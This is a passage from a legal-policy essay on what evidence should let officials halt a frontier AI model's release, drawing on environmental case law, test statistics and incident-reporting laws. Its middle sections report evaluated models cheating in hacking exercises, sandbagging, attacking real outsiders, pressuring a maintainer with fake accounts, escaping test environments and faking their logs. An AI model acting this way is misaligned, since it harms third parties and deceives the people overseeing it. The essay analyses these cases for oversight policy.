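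Normally the manufacturer can demand an expedited hearing before a suspension begins, but in an emergency the EPA can act first. It did so in February 1979 against two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex, after a study found more miscarriages in a sprayed part of Oregon than in an unsprayed one. Dow Chemical, which made them, challenged the EPA's action in court.

In *Dow Chemical v. Blum* (1979), a federal judge in Michigan asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months a suspension hearing would take. He considered the seriousness, immediacy and probability of the harm, the benefits of continued use, and the information available to the agency. He reluctantly upheld the order, saying he would not have issued it himself on that evidence. Other scientists soon criticised the study's methods. The case is a warning as well as a precedent, because the agency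 was able to stop a product based on one alarming new study that nobody outside the agency had properly examined.

The EPA has rarely used this power. In August 2024 it issued its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, of the weedkiller DCPA, which can disturb thyroid hormones in a developing fetus. The agency had estimated that pregnant women handling the product could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the amount it considered safe for the fetus. It based the estimate partly on a thyroid study it had demanded from the manufacturer in 2013 and received only in 2022.

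The DCPA order rested on much better evidence than the 1979 order, but it came eleven years after the EPA asked for the data. An AI law that depended on the same kind of evidence would need a way to get it from developers within days. Otherwise officials would have to choose between acting on one alarming test and waiting until long after a model's release.

### Europe's bar on hypothetical risk

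European courts reached a similar compromise in a different way. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. It imposed the ban even though an expert committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

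In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. They must obtain a scientific assessment of the risk, and if they depart from their own experts' advice, they must give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The court upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed because the Council had met these requirements.

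The judgment leaves plenty of room for precaution, but unlike *Ethyl*'s sliding scale, it requires some evidence that a disaster could happen, however large the disaster might be. The majority in *Ethyl* excluded "hunches or wild guesses", but the European rule makes that exclusion a separate step, which an official would have to complete before multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

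### What carries over to AI

The most useful feature to borrow from these laws is that the official has to find a significant risk, which can be done honestly on evidence that would never support a prediction of disaster. The sliding scale also carries over, since nothing in it is specific to chemicals. So does the practice of adding up inconclusive evidence, provided the pieces are independent. *Ethyl*'s treatment of multiple sources is harder to apply, because lead from petrol and lead from paint add up in the same blood, while two AI models that give the same advice may be little more dangerous than one.

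Other features of the environmental cases have no good equivalent:

- **Dose and response.** The EPA could place people on a scale from 40 to 80 micrograms and say roughly what happened at each level. No such scale connects a model's score on a biology test to the number of people likely to die.
- **Time.** The lead rule took almost three years and produced a record of more than 10,000 pages. The official with Monday's test report has two days.
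- **Mechanism.** Lead, asbestos and benzene were known to injure people, and the doubt concerned how much reached them or by what route. With an AI model, almost every step from the advice to the attack may be in doubt, and one of the steps is a criminal's decision.

AI models are easier to test than chemicals. Scientists could not give people large doses of lead to see what happened, and lower doses might take a lifetime to cause harm. Testers can question a model thousands of times in an afternoon and repeat a suspicious result within two weeks. Very incomplete evidence therefore justifies action for a shorter time with a model than it did with leaded petrol, at least when a test can settle the disputed point.

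### Six versions of an AI trigger

Each version below would let the Secretary suspend a model's release, using wording from one of these laws or cases:

1. *Ethyl*: if the release "will endanger human life";
2. the 1977 wording: if the release "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger human life";
3. waste law: if the release "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to human life";
4. *Benzene*: if it is "more likely than not that the release presents a significant risk of mass casualties";
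5. pesticide law: if there is "a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the 90 days an ordinary proceeding would take";
6. *Pfizer*: if "a scientific assessment of the available data supports the existence of a risk to human life".

The table applies these phrases to the weapons test. As before, a day of telephone calls raises the official's confidence in the result from 30 to 80 percent, and the estimated overall chance of disaster from 6 to 16 percent. Its answers are predictions, since no court has applied any of the phrases to an AI model.

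| Wording | Monday afternoon | After a day of calls |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* | Arguable | Met |
| 1977 wording | Probably met | Met |
| Waste law | Probably met | Met |
| *Benzene* | Not met | Met |
| Pesticide law | Not met | Not met |
| *Pfizer* | Not met | Arguable |

Under the *Benzene* wording, the official can't make the finding on Monday, because they think the test result is probably a fluke, but can on Tuesday, because they now think it is probably real. Under the *Pfizer* wording, the finding depends less on the official's confidence than on whether qualified people have assessed the test. A day of calls to experts might count as an assessment, but the developer would contest that.

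The most surprising result is for pesticide law, which counts only harm that is likely during the 90-day proceeding. A terrorist who got useful advice on Wednesday would probably need longer than that to build a weapon. If only one attack in ten came within the 90 days, the chance of harm during the proceeding would be 1.6 percent, and the release would go ahead. This test works for a weedkiller, because the EPA can stop the spraying later and prevent most of the remaining harm, but not for a model whose weights anyone can copy on the day of release. The drafter should therefore ask whether the harm will occur "or become impossible to prevent" during the 90 days. The full 16 percent chance of harm would then count.

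Any of the six would also cover dangers that the FRONTIER Act misses. None has a closed list of dangerous conduct, so an official could act against the power-grid model whose mistaken advice a human engineer approved. Without a closed list, the power is also easier to abuse. The Clean Air Act protects "welfare" as well as health, and under similar wording an official with a grudge could say that almost any model endangers public welfare. These versions remove much of that risk by limiting the trigger to human life.

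None of the six would reliably apply to the company whose AI research is accelerating. An official could describe how faster research might lead to disaster, but in *Reserve Mining*, illness among asbestos workers at least supported the unproved theory of harm. Without some evidence for the steps between fast research and mass casualties, the official's argument would be close to the conjecture that the court in *Pfizer* ruled out.

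A drafter can combine these wordings so that a longer halt requires stronger evidence. For the first two weeks, the official might need specific evidence that the release "may present" a danger of mass casualties that nobody could prevent after the release. To extend the halt, the official would have to meet the *Benzene* standard and state the size and estimated probability of the feared disaster. Monday's evidence would probably justify the first two weeks, and any extension would depend largely on the result of the repeated test.

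## Capability test results as evidence

Monday's official has only one test result, and most officials who must decide before a release will have little more. A test can be good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability but is much weaker evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets, which work like a written exam, are the easiest tests to run. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a Chinese framework that recommends two of them, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for judging whether a model has crossed a "red line" on biological weapons. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and another team can repeat the test exactly. But a high score shows only knowledge, and the questions may have been in the model's training data. A question set also provides little evidence about whether a model's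 help is "not publicly available", as the FRONTIER Act requires, because test writers usually take the correct answers from published science.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden string of characters. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. An official who relied on the August result in November would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's models could do.

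A human-uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and set both the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model, which makes this the best available test of whether the model adds anything to public sources. In a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. These trials are slow and expensive, and the groups are usually small. Because volunteers can't be allowed to make a weapon, the trials can measure only the quality of a plan or success at a harmless substitute task.

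In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge its answers. Monday's test was roughly of this kind. Expert red-teaming takes days rather than months, and a virologist can spot an error that would ruin the attempt. But an expert can fill in the gaps in vague advice without noticing, and so overestimate how useful it would be to a novice. One precaution is to have experts grade a mixture of the model's answers, textbook passages and deliberately corrupted advice without knowing which is which.

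### From a score to a catastrophe

To get from a test score to an imminent catastrophic risk, the official has to establish four things:

- the score reflects a real ability;
- the ability works outside the test;
- somebody, or the model itself, would use it to do harm;
- the safeguards would fail to prevent this.

Tests are most useful for establishing what a model can do, and they are better at proving that it has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, and a reviewer confirms from the log that it used the intended route, it can break into networks like that one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Some models also recognise tests or underperform on them. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's note on research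 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to.

Tests are weaker evidence that an ability works outside the test. A simulated network may have no defenders watching it, and correct written advice about a pathogen does not give a novice the manual skill to follow it. Realistic tasks and uplift trials reduce this doubt but don't remove it.

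A capability test doesn't measure what criminals intend, so for that the official needs evidence about people, such as intelligence reports or records of attempted misuse. If the concern is the model's own conduct, testers can use alignment evaluations, which is the term UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* uses for tests of whether a model will misbehave rather than whether it could.

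Safeguards need separate tests, because evaluators switch them off in many capability tests to find out the most a model can do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", which included access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. Such results matter a great deal if the developer is about to publish the weights, since users can then remove the safeguards. If the developer will keep the model on its own servers, the official also has to show that users could get round the filters. This was the point in dispute when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June.

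### How much a positive result proves

If few models have the ability being tested, most positive results are false, even when the test is fairly accurate. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance before testing that a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The test detects the ability in 80 percent of models that have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of models that lack it (its false-positive rate). After a positive result, the chance that the model has the ability is about 30 percent.

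Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have the ability, and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 that lack it. An official looking at one of the 135 flagged models should therefore put the chance that it has the ability at 40 in 135, or about 30 percent, which is the figure the official with Monday's report started from.

If a second, independent test is also positive, the chance that the model has the ability rises to about 77 percent. On average, the second test correctly flags 32 of the 40 models that have the ability and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 95 that lack it.

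This large increase depends on the second test making different mistakes. Suppose both tests use the same flawed grading guide, so half of the first test's false alarms recur in the second. The second test then wrongly flags 47.5 models instead of 9.5, and a model that tests positive twice has only about a 40 percent chance of having the capability.

A negative result lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 5 percent to about 1 percent, because only 10 of the 865 models that the test clears have it. But if models underperform and the test's sensitivity is only 40 percent, the test misses 30 of the 50 models that have the ability, and a negative result lowers the chance only to about 3.4 percent. A developer who offers a negative result as proof of safety should therefore have to show how well the test detects an ability that a model does not readily display.

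The table matches each result to a standard of proof, again taking clear and convincing evidence as 75 percent.

| Test result | Chance that the model has the ability | Most demanding standard met |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 30% | Reasonable suspicion, and arguably reasonable belief |
| Two positives with shared faults | 40% | Probably reasonable belief |
| Two independent positives | 77% | Clear and convincing evidence, barely |
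| One negative | 1% | None |
| One negative, if models underperform | 3.4% | None |

The reasonable belief standard has no agreed probability threshold. At a probability of 30 or 40 percent, meeting the standard would depend on whether the official could give specific grounds for trusting the test.

The percentages in the table are the chance that the model has the ability, not the chance of disaster. Suppose two independent positives make the official 77 percent sure that the model has the ability, and the official thinks each of the remaining three steps has a 50 percent chance of happening if it does. The chance of disaster is then 12.5 percent if the model has the ability. The 10 percent statute would permit a halt, because it requires the official to be 75 percent sure that the chance of disaster is at least 10 percent. The will-happen statute would not, because the overall chance of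 disaster is just under 10 percent.

A developer's strongest objection may be to the official's starting estimate, before the test, of the probability that the model has the ability. The test does not supply this estimate. Suppose a positive result is eight times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. One positive result then raises an estimate of 1 percent to 7.5 percent, and an estimate of 20 percent to 67 percent. An official could therefore satisfy the preponderance standard just by starting from a higher estimate. The finding should state the starting estimate and the reason for it, such as how the developer's previous model performed. It should separately state how much the test adds, because both sides might accept that number while disagreeing about where to start.

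### Cheating and the UK institute's tests

The 10 percent false-positive rate in the example is an assumption, and cheating can make the real rate much higher. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model tested had tried to cheat in capture-the-flag exercises. An AI monitor read the record of each attempt, and staff checked the monitor against cases of cheating they had found by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a 14.1 percent rate of attempted cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

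The monitor may have missed some cases, so UK AISI treats its rates as minimums. When questioned, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. If undetected cheating raised the false-positive rate in the example from 10 to 20 percent, one positive result would give only a 17 percent chance that the model had the ability. UK AISI reviews the records behind its published results by hand and believes no model raised its score in them by cheating. This is a good reason to trust its results more than unreviewed scores, though the reviewers cannot count cheating they failed to notice.

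Cheating can also be evidence of a different danger. One exercise was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt is good evidence that the model will sometimes ignore the limits of a task, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved a working version of the exercise.

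On July 28, the institute's security team discovered a more serious incident when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

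The model had described the maintainer as a fictional character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the task in a simulation just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet connection was real. With about four additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

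An official should therefore give little weight to what a model says it would do. Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked despite saying that an attack would harm real people.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or fewer. These rates are for unusually tempting situations, in which the model starts with a record of failed attempts and its safeguards against cyber misuse are off. They are solid evidence that Mythos 5 tends to attack outsiders during hacking exercises. They do not measure how often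 it would do so in a hospital or an accounting firm, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of work.

Low attack rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attacked in the tests, but GPT-5.5 usually gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Tests can also miss rare attacks. A model that attacks in 3 percent of cases has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 100 independent trials without attacking, and a popular model may carry out millions of tasks.

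Under the FRONTIER Act, these results could help show that a model will carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but not that the attack would cause harm on the required scale. The simulated scenarios could not support an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, because that Act has an exception for testing.

### What "cannot rule out" proves

Developers often describe their results in a way that fits none of the legal standards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's published safety framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended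 targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the announcement on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, although the uplift trial and other tests had not settled whether the model needed them. Axios reported that by December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability, the level below Critical.

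Taken literally, a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability describes the limits of its testing. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same about any model. The statement is consistent with either a 3 percent or a 90 percent chance that the model has the capability, so it cannot by itself meet the preponderance standard. It might not even meet the reasonable suspicion standard, which requires specific facts.

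OpenAI's statement carries more weight than its wording alone because it refers to recent results good enough that the company could not rule out the most dangerous level. A developer also has some reason not to exaggerate the danger of its own product, since doing so could invite regulation. The statement would probably justify reasonable suspicion, and it would support a reasonable belief if the underlying results were as strong as the announcement suggests. But a warning that a model may be extraordinarily capable is also good advertising, so an official should not treat the statement simply as an admission against the company's interest.

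The FRONTIER Act places the burden of proof on the Secretary, so the government must still prove its case even if a developer concedes that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. If the burden were on the developer, it would lose by making that concession.

If officials treated every developer's statement that its tests found dangerous capabilities as sufficient grounds for a halt, developers would stop making these statements, and the public would lose an early warning. A better rule would require developers to hand over the test results within 24 hours of making such a statement. Officials could then base the finding on the results instead of the developer's summary.

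### A reliability checklist from the courts

American courts have rules for deciding whether technical evidence is reliable enough to use. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned an anti-nausea drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether others can test an expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

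Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

It would be hard to show that Monday's test satisfies *Daubert*. Another team could repeat the test, which counts in its favour, but the official has no error rate, no sign that outsiders have reviewed the method, and no agreed standard for when advice is good enough to be dangerous. Tests of a model's behaviour can be even weaker evidence. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an earlier UK AISI report that criticised many tests for secret misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

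A reliable test can still fail to support the conclusion an official draws from it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice given massive doses developed a different kind of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An official who went directly from an AI's high score on a biology exam to a forecast of mass casualties would leave a similar gap. To close it, the finding needs separate evidence for each step from the score to the harm.

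When the birth-defect case returned from the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit rejected the families' experts, partly because they would not say that the drug had more likely than not caused the defects, as state law required. An expert who testified only that a dangerous ability "cannot be ruled out" would fail in the same way if the official had to find that the ability probably existed.

None of these rules binds an agency. Even in formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence, though they should exclude irrelevant or repetitive evidence. But Judge Posner wrote in a 2004 asylum case that the "spirit of *Daubert*" applies to agencies too, and an official who ignored it would give the developer an easy argument against the finding.

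Officials should use the courts' requirements as a checklist, but they should not be barred from using every test that a court would exclude. A test that fails on several points can still raise an official's estimate a little. Courts exclude unreliable expert evidence partly to protect juries from being misled, while an official can have technical staff to weigh it. A strict bar would also conflict with the reasoning in *Ethyl*, which let the EPA combine several inconclusive studies. In a partial dissent in *Joiner*, Justice Stevens argued that experts may reasonably judge a body of studies as a whole, even if no single study is enough.

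The checklist also has to cover AI systems that evaluate other AI systems. The UK institute used an AI monitor to find cheating, and Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run their simulated scenarios, although it was also one of the eight models they tested. The federal judiciary has been considering a rule for such evidence, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 requirements to machine output when no expert testifies about it.

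The proposal has stalled. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the responsible committee decided not to recommend action (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee redrafted the rule, but in June its parent body sent the matter back for further study (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions an October symposium on whether courts need the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

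The redraft is still a useful source of questions for an official to ask testers who use an AI grader. Under the committee's explanatory note, a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others could reproduce or audit its output, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, validation studies showing a low error rate may be enough.

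The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, summarised in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He would extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. In capability testing, the case for this is strongest when a tester reports what a model said about itself. Mythos 5 gave correct answers about the harm of an attack, but they would have been a falsely reassuring guide to its behaviour.

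### What would make a test usable

Testers should publish their method, including the score that will count as positive, before they see the results. Otherwise they could change that score afterwards without anyone being able to tell. OpenAI's framework defined the Critical level in advance, but its definition refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so people could later dispute whether a model had met it. Test questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish, so testers could deposit a sealed copy with a government laboratory and publish only the scoring rules.

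Researchers should also measure the test's error rates. They can estimate its false alarm rate by running it on older models that have repeatedly failed to show the ability under thorough testing. They can estimate its sensitivity by taking a model with a confirmed but harmless ability, training it to hide that ability, and checking whether testers find it. Neither method is perfect, since a new model may hide an ability in a way that nobody has tried. More realistic scenarios would improve tests of behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

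Somebody other than the developer should repeat the test. The developer knows its model best, but it has a financial interest in a negative result and may have made the same mistake in every test. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, and UK AISI also gave the records to METR, an independent testing organisation, to review. This arrangement is good, but it took months. An official who has two days needs access agreements, computing power and qualified testers in place before the emergency. UK AISI warns that time pressure may prevent outside testers from making the checks needed for a reliable result.

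The second team should write its own questions and use its own graders. In the worked example, a positive result would then raise the official's probability estimate from about 30 to 77 percent. If the team reran the original questions and repeated the original mistakes, a positive result might raise the estimate to no more than 40 percent.

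## Developer reports and insider testimony as evidence

An official who cannot wait two weeks for a second test may find that the company has already run one. On Monday, the only sign of such a test is the third-hand story about the engineers and their manager. The company could provide better evidence if the law requires it to report what it knows, and so could an employee.

### What developers have to report

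California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

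New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The FRONTIER Act no longer requires death or injury in cases of theft and loss of control. A separate bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is much broader, covering dangerous capabilities, incidents, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report |
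|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | An office in New York's financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Commerce Department |

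*Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the state's deadline, and the law firm Davis Polk identifies the office that will receive the reports. Zhang and colleagues describe the EU's code, which is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But under the FRONTIER Act, the 24-hour report goes to a law enforcement agency, and the developer still has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary, the only official who could order a halt, might learn of the incident two days after law enforcement does. Requiring developers to notify the Secretary within 24 hours too would fix this.

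Most of these rules would not help with Monday's test. A model that gives sound advice on a weapon has not escaped, deceived its developer or hurt anyone, so there is no critical safety incident to report. The FRONTIER Act would make the company publish the results of its formal risk assessments by the day of release, but an informal test by a few engineers might not count as a formal assessment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover the advice if it could pose serious risks to public safety. It would also cover a model that shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believes the implications could be serious. The halt bills handle that case poorly, so the government would at least learn from a report that the research was accelerating.

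### The developer judges its own duty

Each of these duties depends on the developer first deciding that something reportable has happened. The July attack on Hugging Face showed why that decision matters. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Because nobody had died or been injured, only the item on deception might have applied.

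That item has three parts, and the company could dispute all of them. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to deceive anyone. They did so during an evaluation, though not one designed to elicit an attack on a real company. And it was unclear whether an attack with limited financial harm showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that answering such questions requires the information a report is supposed to provide. In August a California official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

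The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, because it covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that leave their test environment and break into another company's servers are a fairly clear case.

The FRONTIER Act and New York's law also start the deadline at a better point. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company whose staff had seen all the facts but never drawn the conclusion could argue that it had discovered nothing. In New York and under the bill, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, whether or not anyone there forms that belief. Under that rule, a regulator in July would have argued that the 72 hours started before the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, because the company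 had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local.

Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or per day under the FRONTIER Act, give companies a reason to report, but nobody can fine a company for an incident that remains secret. The chair of the California committee that held the August hearing thought it "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Companies and their critics also disagree about what the law requires. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a new model. The group thought OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt about the rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). An official should therefore infer very little from the absence of a report, which may mean that nothing happened, that the company read its duty narrowly, or that it is hiding something.

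The FRONTIER Act partly avoids the problem by requiring 72-hour referrals from licensed verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire these verifiers and give them access to their unredacted records, systems and staff.

A referral would be stronger evidence than most of what a developer volunteers, but it has two weaknesses. The 72 hours run from the verifier's determination, so a verifier who keeps investigating has no deadline. The bill also gives verifiers a motive to make referrals too readily. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. No comparable penalty applies to a false alarm. The official should therefore ask for the test results and logs behind a referral and base the finding on those.

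### Admissions and reassurances

A statement that damages the speaker is usually better evidence than one that helps the speaker. When a witness is unavailable, American courts will accept an earlier statement by that witness if it was so contrary to their interests that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it. An opponent can use a company's own statements in court even if they were not against the company's interests, but this rule only makes the statements admissible. How much they prove depends on what the company stood to lose by making them.

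On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. It showed that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and had failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An official could rely heavily on that admission, because outsiders were unlikely to find those signs. OpenAI revealed less on July 21, when it first acknowledged that the attackers were its own agents, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier and somebody might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

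Reassurance deserves much less weight. On Monday, the company's lawyer calls the test result a fluke, as nearly any company's lawyer would. Suppose 95 percent of companies would say this if the result were a fluke, and 80 percent would say it if the result were real. The official's estimate of the chance that the result is real should then fall only from 30 to about 27 percent. Logs showing a specific fault in the test would lower it far more.

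A developer's silence is no better as evidence. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anyone who took OpenAI's silence in June as a sign that its agents were under control would have been wrong.

A company can also limit what outsiders look at. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis. Press accounts differ on the period the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) gives July 7 to 13 and Mission Local gives June 26 to July 13, but both periods exclude May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their analysis is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but no evidence either way about whether OpenAI handled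 the warnings properly, and a finding that cited it would have to mention the restriction.

Even an honest company may report something false, because it relies on logs that its model may have altered. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. An official should compare the developer's logs with records the model could not reach, which the victim of an attack may have.

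Early reports are especially likely to be wrong about causes, as the first accounts of the July attack were. OpenAI said in a July 29 update that it was still working with outside advisers to confirm what its models had done. The full account came 36 days after the company's first statement, within the 45 days that a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act. A provisional order could reasonably rest on a developer's first report, but the official should insist on a corrected report before making a final order. State law merely allows a developer to amend its report, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would require supplements as new information arrived.

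### Delays and public warnings

A company that postpones a model gives up revenue, so a delay can be more convincing than anything its executives say. But companies delay products for many reasons, such as high running costs or a shortage of chips. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request and under protest. The delay revealed what the government thought of the model, and the protest suggests that OpenAI disagreed.

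A delay that a company attributes to failed safety tests is much better evidence. It would easily support reasonable suspicion, and it would support reasonable belief if the company named the tests. But the delay also weakens the case for a halt, because a model that its developer is holding back does not present an impending risk from release. The risk from internal use may remain. In August, for example, OpenAI paused only some of its internal work with Astra. An official would want to know what work continued and what would have to change before the rest resumed.

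When a company cites safety as the reason for a delay or says it "cannot rule out" a capability, officials should demand the test results behind that claim and base the finding on them.

Executives' public warnings are even weaker evidence. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A finding under the FRONTIER Act must concern a particular model, and a warning about the whole industry's direction doesn't identify one. It is also hard to tell whether such warnings go against the speaker's interest, because they serve as advertising and a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

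A plaintiff or regulator would answer that the people giving the warnings have seen models that outsiders have not. That is a fair reason to raise a low starting estimate somewhat, particularly if the speaker describes what they saw. The warnings are more useful against the defence that a particular kind of disaster is pure conjecture. A company cannot easily argue this if its chief executive has publicly described how AI could help to cause that kind of disaster, although it can still argue that its own model could not cause one.

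### An anonymous engineer

The official can weigh what an insider says as courts weigh tips from police informants under *Illinois v. Gates*, by considering the source's knowledge and honesty together with any confirmation.

Suppose an unsigned message reaches the official on Monday evening, before any telephone calls. The writer claims to be an engineer who tested the model three weeks ago and got sound advice in 9 of 20 attempts. The writer also gives the number of the internal ticket that recorded the result and the name of the manager who closed it.

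If the story is true, the writer's basis of knowledge is excellent because it is first-hand. The writer's honesty is unknown. The message could come from a worried engineer, a former employee with a grievance or a competitor.

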